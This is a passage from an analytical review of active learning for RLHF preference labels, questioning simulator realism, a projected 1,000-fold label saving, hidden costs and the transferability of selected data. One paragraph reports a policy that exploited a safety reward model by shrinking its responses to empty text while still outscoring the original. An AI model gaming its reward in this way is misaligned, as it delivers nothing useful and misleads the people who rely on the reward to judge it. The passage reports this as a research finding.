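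The structure of the noise is less realistic. The simulator follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the learners' reward models assume the same formula. A pool of real people may not follow it, even if each person does. Suppose that half the labellers care about accuracy and half about style. The first group scores response A 4 points above response B, and the second group scores it 2 points below. Overall, 55% of the labellers prefer A to B. If the gaps between B and C are the same, 55% also prefer B to C. A single scale that fits both results implies that 60% prefer A to C, but only 51% do, because each group's gap doubles, so almost everyone in the first group prefers A and almost everyone in the second prefers C.

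No single reward function can fit all three comparisons. With many labels, the members of an ensemble would settle on similar compromises and agree even on some pairs they all got wrong, so disagreement would no longer identify the remaining errors. This cannot happen with a Bradley–Terry simulator unless the learner's network is too weak to reproduce the simulator's scores. That is possible because the simulators were much larger than the learners. But both came from Google, and Gemma draws on the same research as Gemini, so they may represent text in similar ways, which would make the simulator's preferences easier to learn than a person's.

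Experiments with a single simulated rater also can't measure the labels saved by choosing whom to ask as well as what to ask. Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, describe a 2026 method that uses D-optimality to select conversations and annotators together. Simulated savings could therefore be too low for a project that knows which of its labellers are reliable, and too high for one that doesn't.

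The choice of labeller can change the result. Oh and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on harmlessness prompts with four labellers, each of which also graded the outcome. With each of the three reward models as the labeller, selected and random pairs gave win rates within about a percentage point of each other. With GPT-5 mini, random pairs gave a win rate of 85% and selected pairs 66%.

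Dwaracherla and Asghari also share the weakness of grading with the same simulator that supplied the labels. A policy that finds responses the simulator scores too highly will do well, and active selection could simply find those responses faster. Oh and colleagues report an extreme case of such overrating with a weaker labeller, a safety reward model they used to tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma policy. The average response shrank from 206 characters to none, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The reward model still scored the policy's output above the original's more than 70% of the time.

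The Gemini simulators are much stronger, and neither Google paper reports anything like this. But a reward model can score well on a preference benchmark and still be a poor labeller. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an 8-billion-parameter reward model beat the chosen judge on RewardBench 2, but using its scores as labels made the tuned policies significantly worse. Evaluating the final policies with a second judge, or with a few hundred human comparisons, would show how much of a simulated saving remains.

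### Testing the projected 1,000-fold gain

Asghari and colleagues expect their algorithm to match, with a million labels, an offline pipeline trained on a billion. To make this projection, they fitted each algorithm's win rate with

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of labels and each algorithm has its own $a$ and $b$. The curve passes through 50% at $n=a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows, and $b$ sets how quickly it does so.

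Let $a_1$ and $b_1$ belong to the efficient algorithm and $a_0$ and $b_0$ to the offline one. The offline pipeline matches $n$ efficient labels when it has $m$ labels such that

$$\left(\frac{m}{a_0}\right)^{b_0}=\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{b_1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=a_0\left(\frac{n}{a_1}\right)^{\rho},\quad \rho=\frac{b_1}{b_0}.$$

The gain is $G(n)=m/n$, which is proportional to $n^{\rho-1}$. Between two numbers of labels, $a_0$ and $a_1$ cancel:

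$$\frac{G(n_2)}{G(n_1)}=\left(\frac{n_2}{n_1}\right)^{\rho-1}.$$

A million labels is 50 times 20,000. For the gain to rise from 10 to 1,000, $50^{\rho-1}$ must equal 100, which gives a ratio of about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio:

| Ratio of exponents | Gain at a million labels, if it is 10 at 20,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.2 | 1,100 |
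| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The data only weakly constrain the projected ratio. The offline curve stops at 200,000 labels, and the efficient algorithm passes that curve's final win rate before 20,000. Measuring the gain beyond that point would require a longer offline run, so the projection extends the measured gain 50-fold and the offline curve 5,000-fold.

Small errors in the exponents matter when extrapolating this far. If both algorithms reach 75% at the matching point and the offline exponent is 0.20, the efficient exponent is 0.436. If the offline exponent were really 0.24, the ratio of the exponents would be 1.8 and the projected gain would be 230. Yet the two offline curves differ by at most 0.8 points of win rate between 100,000 and 200,000 labels. They are easier to tell apart at smaller label counts, but that helps only if a single power law holds throughout.

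The formula also assumes that the win rate can approach 100%. With the same illustrative numbers, it gives a win rate of about 95.5% after a million labels. But the starting policy already answers some prompts correctly, such as a question that asks for one word. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the trained policy could win only about half of those comparisons, and its overall win rate could not exceed 95%.

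The error could go either way. If offline training levelled off at 90%, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be undefined. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which current RLHF methods gained little from much more preference data. When a baseline barely improves, almost any better method appears to save an enormous number of labels. The fits support a gain that grows between 20,000 and a million labels, but a ratio of 1,000 is one point in a range from tens to thousands.

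### Costs that a label count leaves out

Selected pairs can cost more than random ones. Let a random label cost $c$, let the computing for each selected pair cost $s$, and let a selected pair take $h$ times as much labelling work. Selection is cheaper when

$$E>h+\frac{s}{c}.$$

The overhead of selection is a serious objection mainly when labels are cheap, and for human labels $s/c$ is usually tiny. Oh and colleagues measured 181 seconds for each cycle of selection and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, and concluded that the twentyfold overhead was hard to justify. With 64 pairs in a cycle, the difference is about 2.7 GPU-seconds per label, or about 0.2 cents at an assumed price of 3 dollars per GPU-hour. If a human label costs 10 cents, selection breaks even at an efficiency of 1.02. If a language model supplies labels at 0.1 cents each, the efficiency has to exceed 3.2.

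The extra labelling work, $h$, could matter more, since an $h$ of 1.5 would cancel the saving that Melo and colleagues found on Reddit summaries.

Generating the candidate responses also takes computing. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm generates 640,000 responses for 20,000 labels, which is fairly close to their offline pipeline's total of 400,000 responses to collect 200,000 labels, plus more to train the policy. The gap is larger for *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where 30 language models answer each of 60,000 prompts, producing 1.8 million responses instead of the 120,000 that two models would produce. The paper describes its gains as savings in annotation, not generation, and proposes choosing which models to query before any of them responds.

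The biggest drawback of updating the models often could be the wait for labels. An algorithm that updates after every 64 labels needs over 300 updates to collect 20,000. If labels arrived weekly, that would take six years. A standing team of 20 people who needed a minute per pair could label each batch in about three minutes and finish after 17 hours of work each, but they would be idle whenever the models were updating. Larger batches avoid the wait, but nobody has shown that they preserve the tenfold saving.

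The headline figures also omit the labels used for tuning. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried five strengths of regularisation, three numbers of training steps and three output scales for their ensembles, and a full grid of these would contain 45 combinations. Labels for randomly chosen pairs can be reused to test different settings, but an active learner chooses different pairs under each setting, so each setting needs its own labels. At 3,000 labels per run, 45 runs would use 135,000, far more than the 27,000 that selection saved. A developer could tune on a simulator first, if the best settings for a simulator also work for people. Asghari and colleagues state that they did not aim to provide enough detail to reproduce their results, and their prompts come from an internal collection, so a developer could not copy their settings.

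### Whether selected data serves another model

A developer may want to reuse human labels to train more than one model. Unlike random pairs, selected pairs depend on what one model could not yet predict. If that model already predicted that people prefer polite answers, the selection method would not have chosen pairs that test this preference, and a new model trained on the labels might never learn it.

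Two studies of ordinary language tasks tested whether training data selected by one model also helps another. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2018) used each of several models to select a training set, trained every other model on that set, and compared the results with training on random data, repeating the experiment ten times. *On Dataset Transferability in Active Learning for Transformers* (2023) describes the earlier evidence as showing that transfer was unreliable, and warns that a model trained on data selected by another can do worse than one trained on random data. In its own experiments, transfer between pretrained transformers, the family that includes today's language models, was generally reasonable. It also links successful transfer to how closely the two models agree on the order in which they would select examples.

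Neither study used preference labels, which could make transfer harder because they are noisy and depend on the policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* comes closer to testing this, because it trained a separate, larger reward model on the pairs that the heads had chosen. That model did no better with pairs chosen by infomax or double Thompson sampling than with random pairs.

That result could mean that the data did not transfer or that the rules chose badly. The researchers could tell which by also measuring how much the selected pairs improved the heads that chose them. Dwaracherla and Asghari measured only the gain to the learner that selected the pairs, so their savings apply to one model's training. A developer who expects to replace the model within a year should count on a smaller saving, or label some random pairs alongside the selected ones.
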